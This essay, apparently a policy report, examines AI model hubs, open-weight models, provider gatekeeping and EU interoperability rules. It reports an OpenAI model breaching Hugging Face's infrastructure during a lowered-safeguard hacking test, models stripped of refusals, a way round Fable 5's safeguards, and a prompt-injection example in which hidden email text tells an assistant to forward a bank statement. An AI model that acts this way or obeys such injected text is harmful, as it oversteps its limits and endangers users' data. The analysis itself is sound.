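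It's doubtful that 73 percent is a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, though Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. People who want a background removed can use almost any image editor, but people whose requests Gemini has refused have to look elsewhere, so an unfamiliar tool on a hub may attract an unusual number of them. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts, so one person who kept rewording a failed request could appear many times. The figures are good evidence that many people use the site for this purpose, but they don't show what share of its users do.

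Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said it wasn't technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole site. Both replies appear in Senator Maggie Hassan's 30 July letter to the company, released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Hassan asked for details of any attempt to filter and gave the company until 20 August to answer.

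The technical argument probably has some merit. On Hugging Face, the developer of a Space can write the whole web page and run the server behind it, so requests don't pass through a standard form that the hub could check. Replicate, another hub, builds the page itself and processes users' input before passing it to the model, which would make filtering easier. So the obstacle comes partly from how Hugging Face chose to build Spaces.

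Hugging Face could also test the Spaces themselves. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can make such images. When the researchers ran it on Hugging Face, it found Spaces that could. A hub could run a similar check before listing an app, as app stores do, and repeat it after updates. Its usefulness would depend on how many harmless Spaces it flagged, but a human could review those.

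Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for childhood, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's online reporting service and the media regulator. In June the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was to apply from 2 December 2026, once the EU's Council had adopted it. The safeguards requirement could affect many Spaces, since few have any. But if the law holds the person who uploaded a Space responsible, regulators may end up pursuing anonymous hobbyists one at a time, when Hugging Face could act on every Space.

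### Models without their safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety restrictions removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The site prohibits models designed to break into or disrupt computer systems, but removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily give it that purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, said that it turns a model into an "answering machine" and nothing more.

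Some uploaders advertise their models for offensive cyberattacks. In early October Hugging Face removed one with that purpose in its name. A month later it still hosted others promoted for the same use, including some from the same uploader that lacked safeguards. The company didn't explain why it had treated them differently. Developers complained of the same unexplained inconsistency in Apple's app review.

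Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the restrictions themselves, but thought that offering unrestricted models to everyone was a different matter. The added risk depends on how capable the underlying models are, and they are improving. In September Anthropic found that one recent open-weight model could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, with its restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request.

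Banning such models by label would mostly lead uploaders to choose other labels, as the people who saved Civitai's models had already done. Hugging Face could instead test whether popular models comply with harmful requests, but it would still have to decide what to do about those that do. Security researchers have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse them, and Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes for vetted defenders because of that demand. Hugging Face could compromise by checking who users are before giving them access, but the gate on one of the models Stokel-Walker found only required users to accept conditions.

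### Malicious code

Some uploads endanger the people who use them. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 public AI apps on the hubs Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. They found 27 apps with backdoors, hidden code that gives an attacker a way in. Some stayed online for more than a year and spread when other users copied them with the hubs' own copying features.

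That is one app in about 36,000. Careless security was far more common:

| Problem | Apps | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated components with known serious flaws | 139,475 | 14.3% |
| Possible flaws that could let a user's input run as code | 1,442 | 0.15% |
| Possible leaks of passwords or access keys, despite following official instructions | 936 | 0.10% |
| Embedded backdoors | 27 | 0.003% |

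The middle two rows count what an automated tool flagged. Manual checks of a sample of the 936 confirmed many leaks. The developers of the leaking apps had followed the hubs' instructions, so the fault lay mainly with the hubs, some of which let anyone read an app's activity logs. The backdoor count is probably too low, since a tool that searches by fixed rules tends to miss new kinds of attack.

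We can't tell from these figures whether hub apps are safer than those on Google Play. Kotzias and colleagues classed 0.6 percent of Google Play files as unwanted, about 200 times the hub rate of one in 36,000. But the Google Play figure includes nuisance advertising and comes from many antivirus engines, while the hub figure counts a single kind of attack that one research tool could recognise. The counts also don't show how many people used the 27 apps.

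The researchers found no weakness in the barriers between apps on these hubs. Within a single app, though, requests from different people could share a workspace, and the hubs left developers to clean up between users. A phone's sandbox also separates apps, but a phone normally has one owner, whereas a badly built app on a hub can expose strangers to one another.

Hubs also differ in what they allow at the start. Hugging Face lets developers build an app on any base software, while ModelScope accepts only its own official versions. ModelScope's rule is a modest form of advance checking, since it does not check the developer's own code.

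A hub can also increase the harm from a malicious upload by promoting it. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository reached Hugging Face's trending list before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. Most malicious uploads get few downloads, but the trending list showed this one to people who weren't looking for it.

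A hub with millions of models probably can't review every upload by hand, but it might be able to review the most popular ones. Longpre and colleagues found that the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks came to only 2,875 different models, which accounted for almost half of all downloads. If Hugging Face had required human review before a model could trend or enter the top few hundred, it would have had a good chance of catching the fake OpenAI page. It could also have caught the image editors that AI Forensics tested, which were near the top of their category. It wouldn't have caught the re-uploaded models of celebrities, which are numerous and individually obscure.

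### Depending on one hub

Control over open models is now spread among more developers. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Since then, developers outside the top twenty have increased their share of downloads from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent, Longpre and colleagues found. But these developers mostly distribute their models through one site, Hugging Face. The study used Hugging Face's own records, so it doesn't measure traffic to rival hubs.

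Hugging Face's influence also reaches people who run models on their own computers. Many of them depend on llama.cpp, free software that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models without an expensive graphics chip. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) analysed 7,681 code changes the project had accepted by March 2026, along with public statements from the companies involved.

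Hugging Face is involved in each stage between a developer's model and a user's laptop. Most developers publish there, in its file format. A script in llama.cpp converts those files into the format the program needs, and the program can then download models directly from the hub. In February 2026 llama.cpp's founding team joined Hugging Face, so the company now employs the software's main maintainers. Lee and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face is close to unavoidable.

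Because the code is open, anyone can copy it, change the defaults or load a model file from another site. A developer who dislikes Apple's terms can't do the equivalent on an iPhone. Hugging Face's control is softer and depends on most people not changing a setup that works. The project also needed a company to employ its developers. Gerganov's own company had start-up funding but no lasting source of income, and the share of accepted changes made by unpaid individuals fell from about 65 percent in the early months to about 30 percent by 2026.

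Hugging Face's neutrality matters more now that Nvidia is buying it. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that Nvidia would pay $12.93 billion for the site, which has more than 18 million users. He promised that it would stay open to every model builder, cloud company and type of chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Investors in Hugging Face's 2023 funding round included Nvidia and its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which gave the company good reason not to favour any one chipmaker.

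The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, October 2026). Huang's promise rules out requiring Nvidia chips, the crudest form of foreclosure. It would be harder to spot Nvidia giving its own versions of models better search placement or faster updates. Some of this imbalance exists without any misconduct, since llama.cpp contributors have made about 800 changes for Nvidia's chips and about 420 for Apple's, the next highest. The companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

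An attack in July 2026 had already shown another risk of relying on one site, when an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the system took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset, which any user could have uploaded. Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible until OpenAI said that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking skills, for which it had lowered their safeguards.

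The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. Tampering could have done far more damage, because programs that download from the hub by default could have delivered an altered model to people who had never visited the site. A business with its own copies of its models could have kept using them if Hugging Face had gone offline, but it would still have trusted the hub to supply unaltered models in the first place.

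## Does the app store record carry over to AI models?

Experience with phone app stores suggests that a store's review adds less safety than its owner claims, and that a right of access is worth little when the gatekeeper sets the price. Both findings depend partly on how phones work, and AI models differ from apps in what a gatekeeper can check, who gets hurt when a check fails, whether mistakes can be undone, and how easily customers can leave.

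### Checking a product and checking its use

An app reviewer examines a finished product, and a simple one like a torch app does so little that the reviewer can try every function in minutes. If the reviewer misses something, the sandbox limits the damage. People can ask a model almost anything, and nobody can test more than a tiny sample of those requests in advance. Providers test models before release, but they also have to check requests as they come in, as Anthropic does with its classifiers.

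An app with a fake bank login page is harmful whoever installs it. Requests to a model are harder to judge because people with opposite aims can type the same words. A company repairing its own software and a criminal planning to break into it may both paste in some code and ask what's wrong with it. The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in roughly this way. Providers therefore have to judge the person as well as the request. Anthropic and OpenAI vet security workers before giving them less restricted models, whereas Apple doesn't need to vet the people who download apps.

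AI also has no close equivalent of the sandbox. Once a model has answered, the provider can't limit what the customer does with the text. The nearest thing to a second line of defence is the security of whatever an attacker might target, such as a hospital's network, which the hospital has to maintain itself. Bergmayer could propose ending the App Store's exclusivity partly because the sandbox and code-signing would still protect people. That argument is hard to apply to AI, because much less protection would remain if a provider dropped its checks.

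But apps can also change after review. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review and then changed their behaviour to commit fraud, and Google's Play Protect keeps scanning apps after people install them. A single test before release is a weak defence against a developer who adds the fraud later, and a single early check would be just as weak against an AI customer who starts with innocent requests and makes harmful ones later.

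The app store record also applies to AI models on accountability, because neither Apple's figures nor Anthropic's separate mistaken refusals from correct ones. Checking how customers use a model is more intrusive than reviewing an app. App reviewers see a developer's product but not what its customers type into it, while Anthropic stores what businesses send to its strongest models, and some of those businesses compete with it.

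### Who gets hurt

A misused AI model often hurts someone other than its user, whereas supporters of sideloading can argue that people should be free to risk malware on their own phones. For example, strangers tried to use image editors on Hugging Face to undress people in pictures. Those people hadn't chosen the tool, and a warning screen wouldn't have helped them.

This difference also weakens the argument that competition is enough. Someone who worries about malware can buy an iPhone, and Apple's strictness protects them whatever Android users do. Choosing a strict AI provider doesn't give the same protection against misuse, because a hospital that uses only the most tightly guarded model is still exposed to an attacker who uses the least guarded one. Customers therefore have little reason to pay a provider extra for refusing other people's harmful requests. They may prefer one that refuses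 less, since strict safeguards also block some of their own work.

Harm to outsiders is a good reason to have restrictions but a weaker reason to let the seller write them. It also justifies only restrictions that reduce such harm. It doesn't justify Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf, for instance, because Windsurf's customers could still use Claude through other coding tools.

Some restrictions protect both the public and the provider's profits. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyzes the two effects separately, using a mathematical model of AI providers that compete with their own customers. A provider gains by withholding its best model from rivals, and it gains more the further ahead that model is and the more customers it shuts out. But limiting a dangerous model to a few partners can still leave society better off. If Besanson is right, a safety restriction isn't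 necessarily a pretext just because the provider profits from it.

App stores have some experience of protecting people who don't use the apps they host. Apple's private pressure on xAI over Grok helped women who may never have used the app. This also gives limited support to private control over AI, because Apple's reviewers had let in many similar apps.

### Whether anyone can undo a mistake

Apple can take down an app, and an AI provider can withdraw a model from everyone within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Open weights can't be withdrawn like this once they are released, and other people can remove a released model's safeguards, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published derivatives of the Qwen models, which are made by the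 Chinese company Alibaba. These derivatives would all stay online if the originals were deleted.

Releasing a dangerous model by mistake is therefore worse than delaying a harmless one. A developer can release the harmless model a month later, and the public loses a month's use of it, but the developer can't undo the release of a dangerous model. This is the best argument for testing models before release, even though such tests catch only some problems.

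Developers can leave themselves some time to reconsider by selling access to a model before they publish its weights. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. In July it had planned a ten-day gap for an earlier model, Kimi K3. During those days Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model if a customer had found something alarming. Ten or twelve days is short for outside testing, though, and AISI published its comparison with Mythos 5 only after the weights were out.

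However, the contrast with closed models is less sharp than it looks. A customer who gets attack code from Claude still has it after Anthropic closes the account, and a competitor that has trained its own model on Claude's answers keeps that model.

A release also adds risk only to the extent that it lets people do things they can't already do with other available models. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo scores 323 on an index of general ability, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone had been able to download for four weeks, scores 337. If Amazon had held Ergo back, an attacker could have used Kimi instead. An irreversible mistake is therefore most likely when a developer releases the first open model at a new level of ability, and that developer is now usually Chinese. If American companies or regulators delay American releases, Chinese developers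 such as Moonshot can still publish theirs.

Permanence is also what protects customers who keep their own copy of a model from orders like the one that shut down Fable 5.

### How far behind the alternatives are

Apple was the only approved source of iPhone apps for sixteen years in Europe, and it still is in the United States. The strongest evidence that AI is different is how quickly open-weight models match closed ones.

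Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well on an index combining many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, matched a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

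Lags are longer on narrower tests. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability during the first months of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was further behind in cybersecurity. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared benchmarks that have public questions with benchmarks that have secret ones.

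| What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cyberattack tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Public benchmarks, older analysis | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
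| Private benchmarks, older analysis | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that public tests may overstate how well open models perform, perhaps because their developers can train towards questions they have seen. A customer whose work doesn't resemble any benchmark should probably expect a result closer to the private figure. Raschka also points out that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A provider's own staff could be using a model that its customers can't access and open developers haven't yet matched.

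### Switching in practice

A customer who has a dispute with one closed provider can switch to another rather than to an open model. Interconnects counted four substantial companies selling closed models through APIs. The best of these models are close in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and that Google's best model tied with Claude Fable 5.1.

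Switching providers can take little technical work. Moonshot's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so Willison could call Kimi K3.1 Pro with a tool he had already written for that format. Kimi cost $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million returned, half the price of Opus 5.5 and a fifth of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5 at launch. Besanson adds that many large businesses now put routing software between their own programs and the models, which makes it cheaper to split work between providers.

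Business customers seem to switch between model providers. By Besanson's figures, Anthropic's share of the market for business access to models rose from about 12 percent in 2023 to 32 percent by April 2026, ahead of OpenAI at 25 percent and Google at 20 percent. Some of that growth came from new customers rather than customers leaving OpenAI, but developers' dependence on any phone maker's app store has not shifted nearly as much. Microsoft, a big investor in OpenAI, added Claude as an option in its Copilot assistant.

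There are still good reasons to doubt that leaving is easy. Only some of what a business learns about one model carries over to another, and Xu and colleagues add that developers may make this worse on purpose. The tools and instructions a developer publishes for its own model can also help customers adapt a competitor's, so a developer that wants to keep its customers may publish less.

The supply of open models also depends on companies choosing to give them away. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and an API. Chinese developers have filled much of the gap. Longpre and colleagues found that, in the year to August 2025, Chinese models made up 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads of models less than a year old, and American models 15.8 percent. If the US government banned American companies from using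 Chinese models, as some officials reportedly considered, the best open model available to them would be six months behind instead of three.

Someone also has to run the model, which takes computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights eases the problem by letting other companies host the model. But if a big provider suddenly cut off many customers, they would all need computing power at the same time.

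Open models' three-month lag behind closed ones may also matter more than it seems. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A company that uses AI to sort invoices can wait three months for an improvement, but a coding tool that is always three months behind Claude Code will lose users to whichever product has the best model.

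Switching providers also helps little when several of them restrict the same thing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI limit what unvetted customers can do in cybersecurity. Besanson estimated that 95 percent of Anthropic's paying customers were excluded from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By a simple count the share was even higher, since Besanson also reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and gave access to only about a dozen partners, or about one for every 25,000 customers.

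Besanson argues that this kind of advantage lasts as long as the provider withholds the model, because competition among ordinary models doesn't erode it. Later evidence is more encouraging. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, the restricted model of June 2026, on three of its simulated networks for testing attacks, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave its chosen partners a head start of some months, which is valuable to a software company but much shorter than the advantage Apple got from reserving iPhone functions for itself.

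### When a provider gains by serving rivals badly

Between cutting a rival off and treating it fairly, a provider can also give it slower or less reliable service. Besanson's main result is a condition for when that pays. In the model, one provider sells access to rival app makers and also runs an app of its own. It gives rivals worse service than its own app when:

α·m·s_U·[(1−s_U)+s] > p·ρ·η/q

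| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How much of an app's quality depends on the AI service, from 0 to 1; the rest depends on the app maker's own work | 0.6 |
| m | The provider's profit on each customer of its own app | 0.5 |
| s_U | The share of all customers who use the provider's app | 0.3 |
| s | The share who use each rival's app | 0.1 |
| p | What a rival pays for access | 0.1 |
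| ρ | The probability that a rival operates on the provider's model | 0.8 |
| η | How strongly that probability responds to quality: the percentage by which it falls if service gets 1 percent worse | 0.5 or 1 |
| q | The quality of the rival's service, from 0 to 1, including speed, reliability, limits and features | 0.8 |

The values are round numbers chosen to show how the condition works. Better service uses computing power, so the provider has to decide where an improvement earns it the most. Improving its own app attracts customers, a gain of α·m·s_U·(1−s_U), or 0.063. Giving a rival worse service moves some of the rival's customers to the provider's app, a gain of α·m·s_U·s, or 0.009. The two gains add up to 0.072, the left side of the condition.

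The right side is the money the provider loses when badly served rivals leave, which is 0.1 times η here. If η is 0.5, the provider loses 0.05, which is less than 0.072, so giving rivals worse service is more profitable. If η is 1, it loses 0.10, and unequal service of this kind is unprofitable. The provider breaks even when η is 0.72.

Seven-eighths of the left side comes from improving the provider's own app, so the condition covers neglect as well as sabotage. With η at 0.5, a provider that worsened a rival's service only to take its customers would gain 0.009 and lose 0.05, apart from any computing power it saved. It has no reason to sabotage the rival, but it does have a reason to serve itself first when computing power is short. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for part of its treatment of Windsurf. The rival gets worse service in either case and can't easily tell whether it is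 being sabotaged or neglected.

The term η accounts for switching. It combines rivals that close down, move to another provider, or shift part of their traffic elsewhere. If businesses can leave as easily as the optimists think, η is high and the provider gains nothing from unequal service. Besanson uses a baseline of 0.5 and tests values from 0.2 to 0.8, all chosen by judgement because the true figure can't yet be determined from public data. The break-even point of 0.72 falls inside that range, so in this example we can't yet tell whether the provider would gain from unequal service.

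In a two-period version of the model, a provider can also treat everyone equally at first to attract rivals, then let their service decline once moving has become expensive. Suppose a coding tool would earn $5 million with another provider but would have to spend $1 million to move. Its current provider can let its service decline until the tool earns just over $4 million, and the tool will still stay.

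The model has one provider, while the real market for business access has at least three big ones, and Besanson accepts that easy switching between them would weaken a provider's incentive to favor its own apps. The results for particular companies rest on illustrative numbers. On a scale where service quality runs from 0 to 1, Besanson's calibration implies a gap between own-app and rival service of about 0.27 at Google, 0.20 at OpenAI and 0.02 in Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic's gap is small because about 80 percent of its revenue came from businesses and API customers, whom it couldn't risk driving away. ChatGPT, by contrast, brought in about two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue.

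These are predictions, and nobody has systematically measured the gaps. Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over rival coding tools, though the model gives reason to watch that market. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson doesn't count the episode as evidence, because an ordinary shortage of capacity could look the same from outside. A better test would be to send identical requests through a provider's own app and its API repeatedly over months.

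### Does control still restrain misuse?

Apple's control over the iPhone stops most people from installing an app it has rejected. An AI provider's control stops misuse only if attackers can't get a good enough model some other way, and in 2026 they often could.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers took software that security teams had designed to test their own defences, in which an AI model runs hacking tools by itself, and "combined [it] with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

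Both routes get round the provider's control. Someone using an open model has no provider to refuse them, and a buyer of resold access uses a closed model through another person's account, much as Chinese companies reached Claude through "transfer stations". The report doesn't say how many attackers took each route, which matters because stricter identity checks and better detection could reduce resale but would not affect the use of open models.

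The attackers also didn't need the best model. According to Martin, the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The title of NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* sums up the problem. Restricting Mythos 5 to a few partners couldn't have stopped attacks like these, because a cheaper model can find a password that someone forgot to change.

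Open models can do more than that. Software makers sometimes publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users. Lee reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models, so even with that lag it could still do real damage.

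There is still a reasonable case that control helps. Criminals pay resellers for access to closed models, which suggests that open models don't do everything they want, although some may just find resold access convenient. Providers can also make misuse harder by closing accounts. AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives advance notice of what everyone will soon be able to do without a provider's safeguards. During that time, a company with access to the restricted model can find and fix flaws in its own software.

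The head start helps organisations less if they don't install the fixes. The attackers the NCSC described were exploiting weaknesses that their victims could already have dealt with, so a few more months of warning might not have changed much. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) was more hopeful about the response. He was writing after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, when he thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. But he took reports of overstretched emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were fixing the flaws.

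This evidence is about software, which a company can often repair in days or weeks, but Amodei's worry about open weights was mainly about biology. If a vaccine takes years to make, a five-month restriction is too short. Providers would have to keep the dangerous ability out of open models for years, and in cybersecurity their control has so far lasted for months.

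## Which openness rules could apply to AI models

Europe already has two kinds of openness rules for AI, and both apply to older gatekeepers. The European Commission has ordered Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini, and Meta to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp. No authority has yet required a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic to sell access to its models on equal terms, publish a model's weights, or explain why it turned a customer away. Equal terms and explanations have serious advocates, but hardly anyone with the power to require companies to publish weights is calling for it.

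### Rival assistants on Android

The European Commission issued two binding decisions to Google under the Digital Markets Act on 16 July 2026. According to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), they specify how Google must meet duties it has had since March 2024. The decisions carry no fines, so the Commission would need a separate investigation to punish a breach.

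One decision covers AI assistants on Android phones, which about 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open free of charge. They let an assistant do four things:

- start when the user holds down the home button or says a wake word like "Hey Google"
- follow what the user is doing, through the screen, microphone, camera, location and data that apps store on the phone
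- act for the user in other apps or change the phone's settings
- run properly, using the AI models built into the phone or its own, and keep working in the background

For example, a user could ask ChatGPT to order everything on a shopping list. The assistant would open the list in a hidden window, read it, then open the supermarket's app and place the order while the user did something else. At the time of the decision, Google reserved this ability for Gemini. Google must now give other assistants access that works as well as Gemini's on every maker's Android phones, without needless extra steps and even if they aren't the user's default. Most of this is due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

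The closest precedent is the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which listed nine iPhone functions that Apple had to share. Naming functions got better results from Apple than a general duty to cooperate had, so the Android list will probably open at least some functions. But the Commission gave Google a say over who benefits, which it had refused Apple.

Google may require an assistant to pass a certification of its privacy, security and integrity before it can use five of the 11 features. These five let assistants read data across apps, make suggestions from context, carry out tasks in other apps, operate apps in a hidden window and control the phone's settings. Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. After that, applicants should get an answer within four weeks, and independent bodies can also certify assistants.

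Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that these are nearly the most valuable features for a competitor. Some criteria are also vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which no outsider can check with a simple test. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. In the Apple decision, the Commission had rejected security measures that a gatekeeper justified "by the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper". The Commission may think an AI agent that can operate a phone is riskier than a pair of headphones, which seems right.

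Google thinks the safeguards are too weak. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, two of its Android security managers, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), object that the certification doesn't cover live access to the microphone, camera and screen, so any app could ask for it. They add that users can bypass certification altogether, which helps scammers who talk victims through the settings. They also complain that outside certifiers could let assistants in without any oversight by Google, but this is hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's account of who approves those certifiers.

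Kleidermacher and Liderman's best argument concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. An email might contain invisible text telling the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to a stranger. The sandbox wouldn't help, because an assistant with these permissions can read the statement and send it. They want Google and the phone makers to vet such assistants and keep the final say. Apple (2026) raised similar objections to the draft measures, including the risk of phones recording people by accident, though Apple has its own reasons to dislike such a precedent.

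But Gemini reads emails too, so prompt injection is a reason to test every assistant, including Google's. The Commission responds that users must consent to each kind of access and that EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. These safeguards protect careful users better than people being persuaded by a scammer over the phone. Google's 24-hour wait for unregistered apps might suit the bypass, since it slows scammers down without permanently barring anyone. But the decision forbids unnecessary friction, so the two sides would probably argue about whether a day's wait is necessary.

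### Search data for chatbots

The second decision makes Google share data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Chatbots use this kind of data to find current web pages and rank them. Google had offered a version of the data since 2024, but that version removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and excluded chatbots. PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* reports that uptake was negligible.

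The search part of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* now makes chatbots with a search function eligible to receive data from Google. A recipient needs at least 50,000 average monthly users of its search service in the EU. It must also have provided search there for two years or, if it is newer than that, have more than €50 million of investment. Google doesn't have to share its algorithms, and recipients can't use the data to train general-purpose AI models. Each recipient gets the data for at most five years, which pushes it to build its own search technology.

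Google must anonymise the data in three main steps:

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could link several searches to one person.
2. It drops searches that contain rare terms, such as full names, street addresses and passwords, or that are unusually long.
3. It groups users by location, device type and language, so that each person is one of at least 1,000.

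An independent auditor must approve each recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and every year after that.

The Commission also set the price, which was the weak point of several earlier mandates on phones. Google may charge what it costs to prepare, store and send the data, plus a limited return on the capital it uses to do so. If the one-off preparation costs €10 million and ten search engines have applied, each owes €1 million plus its own connection costs. Google can't ask for a share of the recipients' revenue, as Apple did with links. A formula like this is still risky for small companies, because each pays more if fewer apply at the start.

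Google's privacy objection is serious. Its *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that the decision would expose people's searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. The title of Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* sums up the counterargument. For example, only one person may ever have searched for a late-opening vegan ramen bar near Ghent station, but the query doesn't reveal who. The Open Markets Institute sees the privacy argument as a lobbying tactic. That may be partly true, but it doesn't settle whether the anonymisation works. The Commission can change the method if independent tests find a flaw, but nobody could take back data already shared.

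Google must start sharing data in January 2027. It appealed against both decisions in late September (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*) and warned of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). An appeal to the EU's courts doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the dates stand unless a judge intervenes.

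### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Businesses can reach customers on WhatsApp through an API that Meta sells. In late 2025 Meta changed the terms so that a bank could still use AI to answer its customers, but a company couldn't offer a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. That would have left Meta's own assistant as the only general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp.

Competition authorities acted against Meta's exclusion of rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp before finishing their investigations. Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion in December 2025, and Brazil's did the same in January 2026. Meta then tried to satisfy the European Commission by letting rivals back in for a fee. On 9 June the Commission rejected this arrangement and ordered Meta to restore the access rivals had before. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta risks fines of up to 10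 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys, according to Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

Apple had similarly charged a 27 percent commission on American links, and a court took 15 months to respond. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called Meta's fee "not economically sustainable for competitors". In Meta's case, the regulator treated the fee as part of the exclusion and set the price itself, requiring free access. It also gave Meta five working days to comply, in the first order of its kind since 2019, as The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported. Speed matters more for chatbots than it did for app stores, because a new assistant that can't reach users for two years may fail before the case is decided.

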